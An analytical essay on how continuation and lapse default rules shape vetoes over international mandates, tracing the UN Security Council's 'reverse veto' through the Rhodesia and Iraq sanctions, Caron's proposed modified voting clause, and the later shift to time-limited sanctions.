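# The reverse veto: how default rules decide whether international mandates continue or end

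## How a mandate's end date decides who can veto

An international mandate is authority that an international body or a treaty gives someone to do something, such as run a peacekeeping mission, impose sanctions on a state or operate an organisation. Every mandate has a default rule, which settles what happens to it if nobody takes a decision. Some mandates stay in force until a vote ends them, while others end on a set date unless a vote renews them. Where a few members can each block any vote, the default rule determines whether blocking a vote keeps the mandate in force or lets it end.

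Much of the experience with both rules comes from the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and set up missions. Five of its fifteen member states hold a veto. The European Union and the members of several treaties have also had to choose between the rules. The founders of any new organisation would face the same choice, including those of the proposed bodies through which governments would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do.

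### Nine votes and no veto

Under Article 27(3) of the United Nations Charter, Security Council decisions on everything except procedure need nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", as quoted on the United Nations' *Voting System* page. The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms.

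Taken literally, those words would require all five permanent members to vote yes, but the Council reads them more loosely. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith explains in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) that a resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it, even if one or more of the five abstain. She cites the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia for this practice. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can therefore abstain.

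In January 2020 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2504, which extended a mandate for delivering aid across Syria's borders, with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. According to Sievers and Daws, in an article on the Non-Aligned Movement's seats on the Council in 2022, this was only the fourth resolution adopted with four permanent members abstaining, and the previous one was in 1973.

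An abstention still makes it harder for a draft to reach the nine votes it needs. If any seven of the fifteen members vote against a draft or abstain, it can get at most eight votes and fails, so the elected members can also block a decision if enough of them act together. According to the United Nations' repertory of Charter practice, the threshold was seven votes out of eleven until 31 August 1965, when amendments that enlarged the Council came into force.

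The veto does not apply to procedural matters. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's early practice, lists decisions that members treated as procedural without objection, including adjourning a meeting and removing an item from the list of matters before the Council. Under that practice, a permanent member cannot use its veto to keep a subject on the list, but it can use its veto to keep in force a measure that the Council adopted on the subject, because ending the measure is a substantive decision.

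Article 27(3) also limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, a 2026 commentary from a research organisation that follows the Council, this duty has been dormant for decades, and in March 2026 Liechtenstein and thirteen other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution meant to revive it. Reviving the duty would change little for sanctions, because the Council imposes them under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. It might matter more for missions that rest on Chapter VI.

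### Continuing or lapsing

The Charter has no provision on how a resolution ends. The Council can write an end date into a resolution when adopting it, or vote to end it later. If it does neither, the resolution continues. Galbraith reports that the legal scholar David Caron reached this conclusion in 1993.

A mandate without an end date falls under a continuation rule, meaning it stays in force until a vote ends it. Drafters who leave out the date choose this rule whether or not they have discussed it.

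Under a lapse rule, a sunset clause sets the date on which a mandate ends unless a vote renews it. Galbraith's examples are Resolution 954 of November 1994, which extended a United Nations mission in Somalia until a specified date, and Resolution 1343 of March 2001, which put a one-year limit on certain sanctions against Liberia. Under the Liberia resolution, the Council would also consider whether Liberia had complied with its demands when deciding on an extension. Galbraith thinks it is unclear whether such a standard is enforceable in practice. Article 27(3) does not require a permanent member to apply it, and a veto needs no justification.

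The Council can apply each rule to a different part of the same policy. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea, but the sanctions remained in place, as South Korea's representative noted in UN News' *General Assembly debates Russia's veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel*.

The voting rule is identical in the two cases. The question put to the vote is the opposite one, and so is the effect of a veto:

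| Default rule | Vote needed | Who can block it | What blocking achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation rule | A vote to end the mandate | Any one permanent member, or any seven members together | The mandate stays in force |
| Lapse rule | A vote to renew the mandate | Any one permanent member, or any seven members together | The mandate ends on its set date |

A renewal veto is a single member's power to end a mandate by blocking its renewal. Caron coined the term "reverse veto" for the opposite power, to keep a mandate in force by blocking its termination.

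### The reverse veto

Caron introduced the term "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), prompted by statements about the sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. A permanent member uses an ordinary veto to stop the Council from adopting a measure, and a reverse veto to stop it from ending or changing one already adopted. The Charter does not mention this second kind of veto, but it follows from Article 27(3) whenever a resolution has no end date, because repealing a resolution, like adopting one, requires nine votes and no permanent member voting against.

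Caron was troubled by how badly this power fits the usual case for having a veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes the founders' case. In the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, any member of the Council could block action, which led to gridlock. The great powers wanted only themselves to have that right in the United Nations, and they would not join without it. In a joint statement at the San Francisco conference of 1945, they argued that nobody could expect the permanent members to accept an obligation to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". The veto would also let them restrain one another from overreach, lowering the risk of conflict between them.

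On this reasoning, the veto ensures that the great powers agree before they act. If they disagree, the Council does nothing, and none of them has to take part in a policy it opposes. Caron argues that the reverse veto has the opposite effect. Once sanctions are in force, every member of the United Nations must apply them, and a single permanent member can hold the other four to that duty even after all four have changed their minds.

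Defenders of the reverse veto can reply that the four permanent members that now regret the measure did not have to accept it. Each could have vetoed it or demanded an end date in exchange for its vote, and by doing neither it agreed to the terms. This reply has some force against permanent members. It has much less against elected members, which had no veto to bargain with and most of which were probably not on the Council when it took the decision, and none against the many states that have never sat there. Even for a permanent member, consent to sanctions during a crisis is a rather weak basis for sanctions a decade later, when the facts may be quite different. The reply therefore narrows Caron's objection but does not refute it.

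Galbraith argues that the reverse veto can also make members wary of letting a resolution through at the outset, because it will be hard to undo. A permanent member with doubts has a reason to block the resolution, since its doubts may not count after the first vote. A sunset clause largely removes this worry, because a member that comes to regret the measure need only wait for the end date. Galbraith also notes that the reverse veto benefits those who strongly favour an existing resolution, especially if they control how it is carried out. They lose that advantage when the resolution has an end date.

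The renewal veto fits the 1945 reasoning better, because the mandate continues only if the great powers still concur. But it also lets one permanent member end a mission that the other fourteen members want to keep, on a date fixed in advance and perhaps with nothing to replace it. Whether that is worse than an unwanted mandate that nobody can end depends a good deal on what the mandate is for.

### A worked example

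A simple calculation illustrates how much the two rules can differ. Suppose that five states hold vetoes over a mandate. At each vote, each state has a 10% chance of wanting the mandate to end, independently of the other four and of its own earlier views, and it always uses its veto to get what it wants.

Under a lapse rule, the mandate survives a renewal only if none of the five wants it to end. The probability of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times:

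0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

To survive five renewals in a row, the mandate has to pass this test five times:

0.9^25 ≈ 0.07, or 7%.

Under a continuation rule, the mandate ends only if all five want it to end at the same time:

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or 0.001%.

Even five separate attempts to end the mandate would raise the chance of success only to about 0.005%. The five states have the same wishes in both cases, but a mandate that expires unless renewed will very probably be gone after five renewals, while one that continues until the states vote to end it is close to permanent.

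Most of the difference between the two rules comes from the number of veto holders. If only one state holds a veto, the mandate has a 10% chance of ending at each vote under either rule. Each additional veto holder multiplies the chance of surviving a vote under the lapse rule by 0.9, and the chance of ending at a vote under the continuation rule by 0.1. The length of the term also matters. If the same mandate came up for renewal twice instead of five times, its chance of surviving would be about 35%. For an even chance of surviving all five renewals, each of the five states' probability of wanting out would have to fall to about 2.7% per vote.

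The example leaves out several things, some of which change the figures considerably. One is that a resolution needs nine votes to pass. Even if all five permanent members vote to renew, four of the ten elected members must also vote yes. This hardly matters when the elected members are broadly in favour. But if each had a 50% chance of voting yes, the chance of getting at least four would be about 83%, and the mandate's chance of surviving one renewal would drop from 59% to 49%. The nine-vote requirement also makes it harder to end a mandate under the continuation rule.

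The assumption that states always use their vetoes is also too strong, as the four abstentions on Resolution 2504 suggest. Suppose that a state on the losing side abstains half the time. The chance of surviving one renewal under the lapse rule then rises to 77%. Under the continuation rule, the chance that no state vetoes an attempt to end the mandate rises from 0.001% to about 5%, a far larger increase proportionally. The 0.001% figure thus depends heavily on every supporter of the mandate being willing to cast the only veto, and is better read as a limit than as an estimate.

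Then there is independence. States have allies, and they react to the same events. If the five always wanted the same thing, they would in effect be one veto holder, and the two rules would again give the same result. The actual Council lies somewhere in between. Security Council Report finds that China has cast fifteen vetoes since 2007 and that it cast every one of them together with Russia, although it has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone. France and the United Kingdom have cast none for more than three decades. If only two of the five behaved as independent veto holders, the mandate would survive one renewal with probability 81% under the lapse rule, and an attempt to end it under the continuation rule would succeed with probability 1%. The gap is smaller than with five, but it is still wide. (A state that has not vetoed for decades can of course still do so, and the others know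 it.)

The example's largest omission is probably bargaining. In the example, each state votes according to whether it wants the mandate. Real members can threaten a veto and then settle for changed terms, so some of the endings in the example would in practice be renewals of an altered mandate. The voting record is a poor guide to how often this happens. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments up to the end of 2025, but this leaves out what diplomats call the pocket veto, in which a threat keeps a draft from coming to a vote or changes its content beforehand. Reverse vetoes are probably even harder to see in the record than renewal vetoes. When a mandate has an end date, the Council must either vote or let it lapse. Without one, members who want to end a measure have little reason to propose a draft that a permanent member has promised to defeat, so the measure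 can continue for years without anyone casting a veto.

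## Rhodesia and Iraq: sanctions that only a new vote could end

In its first forty-five years the Security Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa in 1977, according to the Global Policy Forum, a New York organisation that monitored the United Nations. Iraq followed in August 1990. The sanctions on Rhodesia and Iraq had no end date, so a continuation rule applied to both, and each time the permanent members disagreed about what was needed to end them. The disagreement lasted little more than a week over Rhodesia and about twelve years over Iraq.

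### Rhodesia, 1979

In November 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Britain treated the declaration as a rebellion. The Council imposed selective sanctions in Resolution 232 of 1966, extended them to almost all trade in Resolution 253 of 1968, and set up a committee to monitor them.

In late 1979 the parties to Rhodesia's civil war negotiated a ceasefire, a new constitution and elections at Lancaster House in London. A British governor arrived in the colony that December to run it until independence. Britain then told the Council that the rebellion was over. It argued that member states no longer had a duty to apply the sanctions because the situation that had led to them no longer existed. Britain lifted its own sanctions without asking for a vote, and the United States did the same a few days later.

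The Soviet Union and the African Group, the bloc of African states at the United Nations, objected. They argued that because the Council had made the sanctions binding on every member, only the Council could release members from them. In their view, even if the rebellion was over, Britain had no authority to decide for other members, or even for itself, that the sanctions no longer applied.

Britain's argument has some merit, because the Council can impose sanctions only in response to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and it is hard to justify punishing a rebel regime that has handed over power. But if Britain could decide that a measure had met its purpose, so could any other state, including one with a much weaker case that simply wanted to resume trading. Sanctions depend on states applying them together, and few would last long if each state could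 decide for itself when they had ended.

On 21 December 1979, the Security Council adopted *Resolution 460* (1979) by thirteen votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia abstaining. The Council decided "to call upon Member States to terminate the measures" against Southern Rhodesia and dissolved the monitoring committee.

The episode counts as a precedent because the Council formally voted to end the sanctions, which would have been unnecessary if they had already ended, as Britain claimed. Britain also joined in the decision, which fits Caron's conclusion that a resolution does not expire by itself.

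It is a weak precedent, though, partly because the wording avoids the disputed point. The Council called on members to terminate the measures, which addressed the states still applying them but left open whether Britain and the United States had broken their obligations in the days before. Governments that shared Britain's view could therefore vote for the text as a formality, and those that shared the African Group's view could cite it as proof that a vote was necessary.

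The larger weakness is that nobody tried to keep the sanctions going. The Soviet Union could have used a reverse veto but abstained. If it had voted against ending them, Britain and the United States would very probably have gone on trading with Rhodesia, and many other states might have followed. We can therefore learn little from the case about what happens when one permanent member insists on keeping a measure that others think has served its purpose. Galbraith also leaves some room for Britain's view by making an exception for a resolution that can be "interpreted to expire as a matter of law". If any resolutions fit that exception, those on Rhodesia probably do.

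### How the embargo on Iraq outlasted its first purpose

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later, in Resolution 661, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, except for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. The sanctions scholars David Cortright and George Lopez, quoted in Allain's *Criminal Enforcers*, call the result "the longest, most comprehensive, and most severe multilateral sanctions regime ever imposed".

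The stated aim of Resolution 661 was to get Iraq out of Kuwait and restore the Kuwaiti government. In November 1990 the Council added Resolution 678, which authorised states to use "all necessary means" for the same purpose and "to restore international peace and security in the area". Neither resolution had an end date.

By the end of February 1991, a coalition led by the United States had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Under the reasoning Britain used in 1979, the duty to apply the embargo would arguably have ended then. But American and British officials said that month that the sanctions should stay in force after the fighting. Either government could keep them in force by vetoing any resolution to end them, which Caron, responding to these statements, called a "reverse veto".

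The Council gave the embargo a new purpose in April 1991. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to accept liability for the damage it had done. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had met the weapons requirements. The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days, considering the Iraqi government's policies and practices more generally.

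These provisions left the default rule unchanged. If a review produced no decision, the embargo continued, whereas a sunset clause would have ended it. The embargo did not depend on the reviews, so it stayed in force when the Council suspended them in September 1998, after Iraq had stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors. The Council also had to agree that Iraq had met the condition for ending the oil ban, so a permanent member could block a finding of compliance as easily as a resolution to lift the ban.

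The tests were also vague. The Geneva International Centre for Justice (GICJ) points out in *Iraq twelve years of sanctions* that Iraq had to complete "all" the actions that Resolution 687 contemplated and, under a later resolution, to have "cooperated in all respects". It argues that deciding whether Iraq had done so became a subjective or political matter. GICJ is a campaigning organisation, but its point about the wording seems right. Precise tests would not have removed the reverse veto, but they would have made it more embarrassing to use.

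In May 1991 John Major, the British prime minister, said that Britain would veto any weakening of the sanctions while Saddam Hussein remained in power. No resolution made Saddam's removal a condition for ending the embargo, and the Council probably would not have adopted one that did. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, similarly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

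The reverse veto allowed two governments to replace the Council's conditions with their own. They could announce that they would vote against ending the measure until a new condition was met, without having to propose that condition or win nine votes for it. This also weakened the embargo as a tool for disarmament, since Iraq had less reason to comply if compliance would not bring relief.

The reverse veto does not fully explain how long the Iraq embargo lasted. Iraq hid much of its biological weapons programme until 1995 and repeatedly obstructed inspectors, so in the early years many Council members that disliked the embargo would have found it awkward to certify compliance. An American-led survey group concluded only after the 2003 war that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991. Without a reverse veto, the embargo might well have lasted several years, but it is much less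 likely to have lasted almost thirteen.

This can't be judged from the voting record. No permanent member ever vetoed a draft to lift the embargo, because no member brought one to a vote. Galbraith, relying on the philosopher Joy Gordon's history of the sanctions, writes that the United States' reverse veto prevented the Council from easing them after the war.

### Oil for food: a temporary programme inside an open-ended embargo

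The Council's main response to hardship in Iraq was to let the country sell some oil under United Nations supervision and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. The legal scholar Lutz Oette (1999), in *Die Entwicklung des Oil for Food-Programms*, notes that the Council proposed this as a temporary measure in Resolution 986 of April 1995. Iraq's government at first refused the terms, and the programme began only in December 1996. Almost three years later, Oette saw no end to it.

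The Oil-for-Food Programme ran in phases of 180 days, and the Security Council had to renew it for each new phase. A lapse rule therefore applied to the relief, while a continuation rule applied to the embargo. If the Council had failed to renew the programme, Iraq would have lost its legal oil income and the trade ban would have remained. Any permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the relief or to keep the embargo in place.

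Under this arrangement, France and Russia, which opposed the embargo, could threaten to veto a renewal, but an actual veto would have hurt the Iraqis they said they wanted to help and their own companies that traded under the programme. A renewal veto is most useful to a state that prefers the situation after the lapse, and on the whole France and Russia did not.

They could still use the deadlines to bargain. In mid-2001 Britain and the United States proposed to loosen the controls on civilian goods and tighten those on smuggling and military items. Russia threatened a veto, the sponsors dropped the plan for the time being, and the Council renewed the programme for five months on its existing terms. That November the members reached a compromise in Resolution 1382, which made "important modifications" to the sanctions, according to *Sanctions applied by the European Union*, in the 2002 yearbook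 of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The deadlines forced the members to negotiate every few months about the relief and the controls, but nothing forced them to reconsider whether there should be an embargo.

In Resolution 1284 of December 1999, the Council offered to suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated with a new inspection body. Each suspension would last 120 days, and the Council would have to vote to renew it. A single permanent member could then have brought the embargo back by vetoing the renewal. Iraq refused the terms, so the renewal procedure was never used. France, Russia and China had abstained in the vote on the resolution, as Jutta Burghardt recalls in *The humanitarian situation in Iraq, the humanitarian program 'Oil for Food'*. Burghardt headed the World Food Programme's office in Iraq and resigned over the sanctions in March 2000. In her view, the resolution brought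 the question of the embargo to a dead end.

### What the embargo cost

Burghardt was one of several senior officials to resign. Hans von Sponeck, who had run the United Nations humanitarian programme in Iraq, left the same year. According to a July 2000 report in the Global Policy Forum's archive, he described the situation of civilians as critical, listing diarrhoea, respiratory disease and malnutrition, especially among children. He also said that oil for food was not working. In *Iraq*, written for the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI), he argued that national political interests had made it impossible to apply the sanctions objectively.

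The people who gave these accounts had come to oppose the policy, which is a reason for caution, but they had also seen its effects firsthand. The most widely quoted evidence at the time came from a survey published in 1999 by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. It was carried out with the Iraqi government in the parts of the country that the government controlled. The survey put the death rate of children under five at 56 per thousand births in 1984–1989 and 131 per thousand in 1994–1999. UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the death rate had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Many critics of the sanctions turned this into the claim that sanctions had killed half a million children.

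That claim has been discredited. Several large surveys after the 2003 invasion, when the old government could no longer influence the results, found no comparable rise in child deaths during the 1990s. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli reviewed the evidence in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that Iraq's government had manipulated the 1999 data. The government had a motive, because high figures were an argument for lifting the embargo.

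The later surveys do not show that the embargo was harmless. Incomes collapsed, malnutrition was widespread and public services decayed, though the embargo's effects are hard to separate from those of the 1991 bombing and of the government's own choices, including its long refusal of oil for food. The correction matters most for arguments that rest on the scale of the deaths, such as Allain's view that the sanctions amounted to crimes against humanity. It matters less for Caron's objection to the reverse veto, which he made six years before the UNICEF survey and which would stand even if the embargo had done little harm.

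### 2003: the embargo ends and an old authorisation returns

The embargo ended on 22 May 2003, when the Council adopted Resolution 1483. By then the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq and were governing it as occupying powers. The resolution lifted the trade restrictions except those on arms and gave the oil-for-food programme six months to wind up.

By then, the United States and Russia had switched positions. The United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraqi oil could be sold and the country rebuilt. Russia, which had long wanted to end them, suggested in April 2003 that they stay until inspectors had settled the question of Iraq's weapons, as Resolution 687 required. All five permanent members have a reverse veto, so Russia could now keep the sanctions in place with the same power the United States had relied on earlier. This gave Russia some leverage in the negotiations,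 which also settled the United Nations' role under the occupation. Russia eventually voted for the resolution.

The United States and Britain based their legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 on Resolution 678, which had authorised the use of force in 1990. They argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authorisation and that Iraq's breaches of Resolution 687 had revived it. In 1979 Britain had argued that duties under a resolution end when its purpose has been achieved. In 2003 it argued that a permission to use force had survived for twelve years after the liberation of Kuwait. The two positions can be reconciled, because in Britain's view Iraq had never met the ceasefire terms. But in both cases Britain relied on its own interpretation of a text that gave no end date.

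White (2004), in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, regards this kind of interpretation as a greater danger than any excess by the Council itself. He argues that a resolution expresses the will of the Council as a body, which individual members should not misconstrue. If a resolution has no end date, the danger grows as the members that adopted it leave the Council and circumstances change from those they had in mind.

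Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, thinks that if Resolution 678 had contained a procedure for ending it without a veto, the Council would presumably have ended it before the United States could cite it in 2003. That may be too confident. Most governments seem to have believed that the authorisation had expired with the liberation of Kuwait, so they would have had little reason to call a vote on ending it. Calling one might even have suggested that it was still in force. By late 2002, however, the American view that the authorisation survived was widely known, and a vote would have had an obvious purpose.

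### Caron's modified voting clause

The procedure Galbraith has in mind comes from Caron's 1993 article. He proposed that the Council write into a resolution, when adopting it, "a modified voting procedure for future use in terminating the action taken". Under such a modified voting clause, the measure ends if a set number of the Council's fifteen members vote to end it, and a permanent member's vote counts like any other. Each permanent member can still veto the original resolution.

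Applied to Iraq, it would have worked roughly as follows. Resolution 661 would have stated that the embargo would end if, say, twelve members voted to end it. A member could have called that vote in 1996 or 1999. With twelve votes in favor, the embargo would have ended even if the United States and Britain had voted against ending it. Otherwise, it would have continued without renewal.

This last feature distinguishes the clause from a sunset clause, which creates a renewal veto and may tempt the target to hold out until the measure expires. A modified voting clause keeps the measure in force by default and changes only the vote needed to end it.

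Caron's legal argument starts from the sunset clause. Nobody seriously disputes that the Council may use one, and *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) found "no doubt" on this point. A measure that expires on a set date ends without a further resolution, and no permanent member gets a chance to object. The Charter therefore cannot require nine votes and no veto every time a measure ends. If the Council may decide in advance that a measure will end on a certain date, it should also be able to decide in advance that the measure will end when a certain event occurs, such as a vote by twelve members.

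He also draws support from the United Nations Compensation Commission, which the Council created in 1991 to pay claims against Iraq for losses caused by the invasion. The Council's fifteen members also made up the commission's Governing Council, which took decisions by nine votes with no veto. The five permanent members had thus already agreed that the Council's members could decide important questions involving billions of dollars under a different voting rule.

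This example is useful but does not quite settle the matter, because the commission was a subsidiary body carrying out a Council decision, whereas a modified voting clause would undo one. Galbraith replies that the power to carry out a decision is the riskier one to delegate. Those who implement a resolution can exceed their authority in ways that are hard to predict, as she thinks the use of Resolution 678 in 2003 showed, while those who may only end it can do just that. She argues that if the Council can delegate the power to implement its decisions, it should also be able to delegate the power to end them.

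Caron also wanted the clause to name the paragraphs it could end. Resolution 687, for example, covered the ceasefire, the border between Iraq and Kuwait, disarmament, compensation and sanctions. A clause applying to the whole resolution would have let twelve members reopen the border question or cancel compensation for people who had already filed claims, and few permanent members would have accepted that. If the clause applied only to the paragraphs on trade, the Council could end the embargo and leave the rest in force. Naming the paragraphs also prevents a later dispute about what the vote has ended.

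### How many votes?

The number of votes required to end a measure determines how many members it takes to keep it in force. With fifteen members and a threshold of twelve, any four can do so by withholding their support.

| Votes needed to end the measure, with no veto | Members that can block together | Most permanent members that the others can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 11 | 5 | 4 |
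| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 |

If nine votes were enough to end a measure, the ten elected members could end it against the wishes of all five permanent members, which none of the five is likely to accept. If fourteen were needed, two allies could keep it in force, so the rule would have changed nothing in Iraq's case. A threshold of twelve would take the reverse veto away from any group of three or fewer members, but any four could still keep a measure going, whether or not they included a permanent member.

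Even a twelve-vote threshold might have been too high to end the sanctions on Iraq. The United States and Britain would have needed only two more members to abstain, and both had influence over elected members that depended on them for aid or security. In 1999, when the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which set out a plan to suspend the sanctions, eleven members voted for it and only Malaysia joined the three permanent members that abstained. This is imperfect evidence, because a member could vote for suspending sanctions and still favor lifting them, but it suggests that fewer than twelve members would then have voted to end the embargo outright. The clause would probably have had its effect earlier or later than 1999, or through bargaining, because the United States and Britain would have had to keep two other members on their side.

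If each of the Security Council's fifteen members independently has an 80% chance of voting to end a measure, the probability that all five permanent members agree, as the ordinary rule requires, is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The need for four elected members as well hardly changes this. A clause that also lets any twelve members end the measure raises the probability to about 69%. If each member has only a 50% chance of voting to end it, the ordinary rule gives about 3%, and the clause adds little more than one percentage point. The clause therefore matters when most of the Council wants to end a measure and a few members oppose this, but it makes little difference when opinion is evenly divided.

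### Can a permanent member give up its veto in advance?

The legal objection is that the veto comes from Article 27(3) of the Charter, and a permanent member cannot waive it by voting for a resolution. If ending sanctions is a substantive decision, each permanent member must be able to veto it, whatever an earlier resolution provides. The Council cannot change this rule, because amending the Charter requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members.

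Caron's reply follows from his argument about sunset clauses. He argues that the Council decided, when it adopted the resolution, that the measure would last until twelve members voted to end it, so the later vote is not a new Council decision under Article 27(3). Every permanent member could have vetoed the resolution, so none has lost a Charter right. Each has agreed to a measure of limited duration, much as it does when it accepts an end date.

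Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, reason similarly about a different device, the 2015 resolution on Iran that any one party to the nuclear deal could undo. They conclude that the device did not weaken the veto, because all five permanent members had to accept it as part of a substantive resolution. They add that such a mechanism could not take effect if members tried to introduce it through a purely procedural resolution over a permanent member's objection, because it would reduce the veto without amending the Charter. This limit would also apply to Caron's clause.

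The legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi objects that only the Council can decide that a threat to peace has ended, and that the founders meant the permanent members to have a veto over that decision as well as over the finding that a threat exists. He concedes that practice does not fully match this view, since the American-led command in Korea concluded the 1953 armistice without further approval from the Council. Galbraith replies that the power to end a threat finding is more modest than the power to make one, because it can only end extraordinary measures. She adds that even if Sarooshi is right, the Council could still let twelve members end the sanctions, provided that they did not also declare the threat over.

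The US Congress used to grant the president powers that it could withdraw by a vote, without the president's signature, as in the Lend-Lease Act of 1941. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional, on the ground that Congress can legislate only through the procedure laid down for passing laws. A strict reader of Article 27(3) could likewise argue that the Security Council can act only through its prescribed voting procedure. The analogy is rather loose, however, because the Charter has no provision on how resolutions end, and the Council has long interpreted its voting rules flexibly, as it does when it counts an abstention as concurrence. The Council also faces no court review comparable to the Supreme Court's review of Congress. On balance Caron's argument seems stronger, though it has not been tested in practice.

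The greater obstacle has been political. Galbraith reports that when Caron described his idea to a lawyer at the mission of one of the permanent members, the reaction was "quick and dismissive". The five have good reason to resist, because a state that expects to favour a measure for a long time loses its reverse veto. Galbraith adds that a government considering military action might rather act without a resolution, for instance by claiming self-defence, than accept one that others could easily end. She thinks that such a state might agree to a clause with a high threshold, for the legitimacy a resolution brings. She also warns that frequent use of such clauses could make the Council's decisions less stable.

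The Council appears never to have adopted a modified voting clause of the kind Caron proposed. Galbraith found in 2015 that it had almost never let anyone else end a resolution, except in a few cases where sanctions ended on a report from the Secretary-General. The Iran resolution came closest, but it allowed a single state to act, whereas Caron wanted a large majority. Sievers and Daws report that some sanctions committees have occasionally used "negative consensus", under which a proposal passes unless all members reject it. This prevents a single member from blocking a proposal, but only within a committee.

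After Iraq, the Council turned to end dates instead, as it later did for its sanctions on Mali. The permanent members have reason to prefer end dates to Caron's clause. An end date replaces each member's reverse veto with a veto over renewal, while Caron's clause would leave them with neither.

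## Mali and North Korea: time limits and the vetoes they create

Ten years into the embargo on Iraq, the Security Council began to write end dates into its new sanctions. This let any permanent member end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did with the United Nations sanctions on Mali in August 2023. In March 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of monitoring for the sanctions on North Korea, but those sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date.

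### The first end dates

In May 2000 the Council banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were fighting over their border. Resolution 1298 limited the ban to twelve months, after which the Council would decide whether the two governments had complied and whether to extend it. The governments signed a peace agreement that December, and the ban lapsed in May 2001.

The Council soon set similar limits elsewhere. In July 2000 it imposed an eighteen-month ban on imports of rough diamonds from Sierra Leone, where diamond sales funded a rebel army. That December it put a twelve-month arms embargo on the parts of Afghanistan under Taliban control. In March 2001, Resolution 1343 imposed a fourteen-month arms embargo on Liberia and twelve-month bans on its diamonds and on travel by its senior officials. There was a partial precedent from 1995, when the Council suspended its arms embargo on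 Rwanda's government and provided that the embargo would end permanently a year later unless the Council decided otherwise.

Iraq was the main reason for the change to time-limited sanctions. The title of Oette's 2002 article on the Iraq sanctions includes both "Never again!" and "the end of unlimited sanctions". France and Russia could not get those sanctions lifted, but new sanctions needed their votes or at least their abstention, so they could ask for an end date in return. France pressed most openly for time limits, which American officials generally disliked.

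The Council never turned the practice into a rule. It set up a working group on sanctions in April 2000, but members could not agree on time limits. In *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, the legal scholar Kristen Boon describes an impasse that held up a larger package on the working methods of sanctions committees. She argues that clear criteria for lifting sanctions, like clear criteria for imposing them, make sanctions more effective.

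Oette was also premature in declaring the "end of unlimited sanctions". In January 2002, four months after the attacks of 11 September, the Council replaced the expiring measures against the Taliban with sanctions that had no end date. It would review them after a year and then either continue or improve them. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006 and on Libya in 2011 had no end date either. On the whole, the Council has put end dates on sanctions that respond to civil wars and left them off when the concern was terrorism or nuclear weapons. In those cases the permanent members mostly agreed on the aim and did not want the target to simply wait for the sanctions to expire. The main exception is Libya, where the sanctions responded to a civil war but had no end date.

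Eritrea has been sanctioned under both rules. The arms ban of 2000 expired after a year. In December 2009 the Council imposed new sanctions on Eritrea, for supporting armed groups in Somalia and for its conduct in a border dispute with Djibouti, and set no end date. From about 2014 the United Nations' own monitors reported every year that they had found no conclusive evidence of Eritrean support for al-Shabaab, the main Somali group. The Council lifted the sanctions only in November 2018, after Eritrea had made peace with Ethiopia. The comparison is imperfect, because Eritrea refused to let the monitors in and the dispute with Djibouti was still open. But under a lapse rule, somebody would have had to argue for renewing the sanctions each year, when the Council had the monitors' findings in front of it.

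### Which sanctions expire

Fifteen sanctions regimes were in force at the end of 2025. Most have a group of expert monitors, usually called a panel of experts, with its own mandate.

| Target of the sanctions | What happens if the Council takes no decision | Expert monitors |
|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | They end in May | Yearly mandate |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | They end in July | Yearly mandate |
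| Central African Republic | They end in July | Yearly mandate |
| Sudan (Darfur) | They end in September | Yearly mandate |
| Haiti | They end in October | Yearly mandate |
| Yemen | The asset freeze and travel ban end in November; the arms embargo on the Houthi movement continues | Yearly mandate |
| Libya | They continue, except for curbs on illicit oil exports | Mandate of about a year |
| Al-Shabaab (Somalia) | They continue | Yearly mandate |
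| Taliban | They continue | Mandate of about a year |
| Islamic State and Al-Qaida | They continue | Mandate of about three years |
| North Korea | They continue | None since April 2024 |
| Iran | They continue, though Russia and China deny that they are in force | In dispute |
| Iraq's former government | They continue | None |
| Lebanon (2005 killing of Rafic Hariri) | They continue until a committee reports that court proceedings are over | None |
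| Guinea-Bissau | They continue | None |

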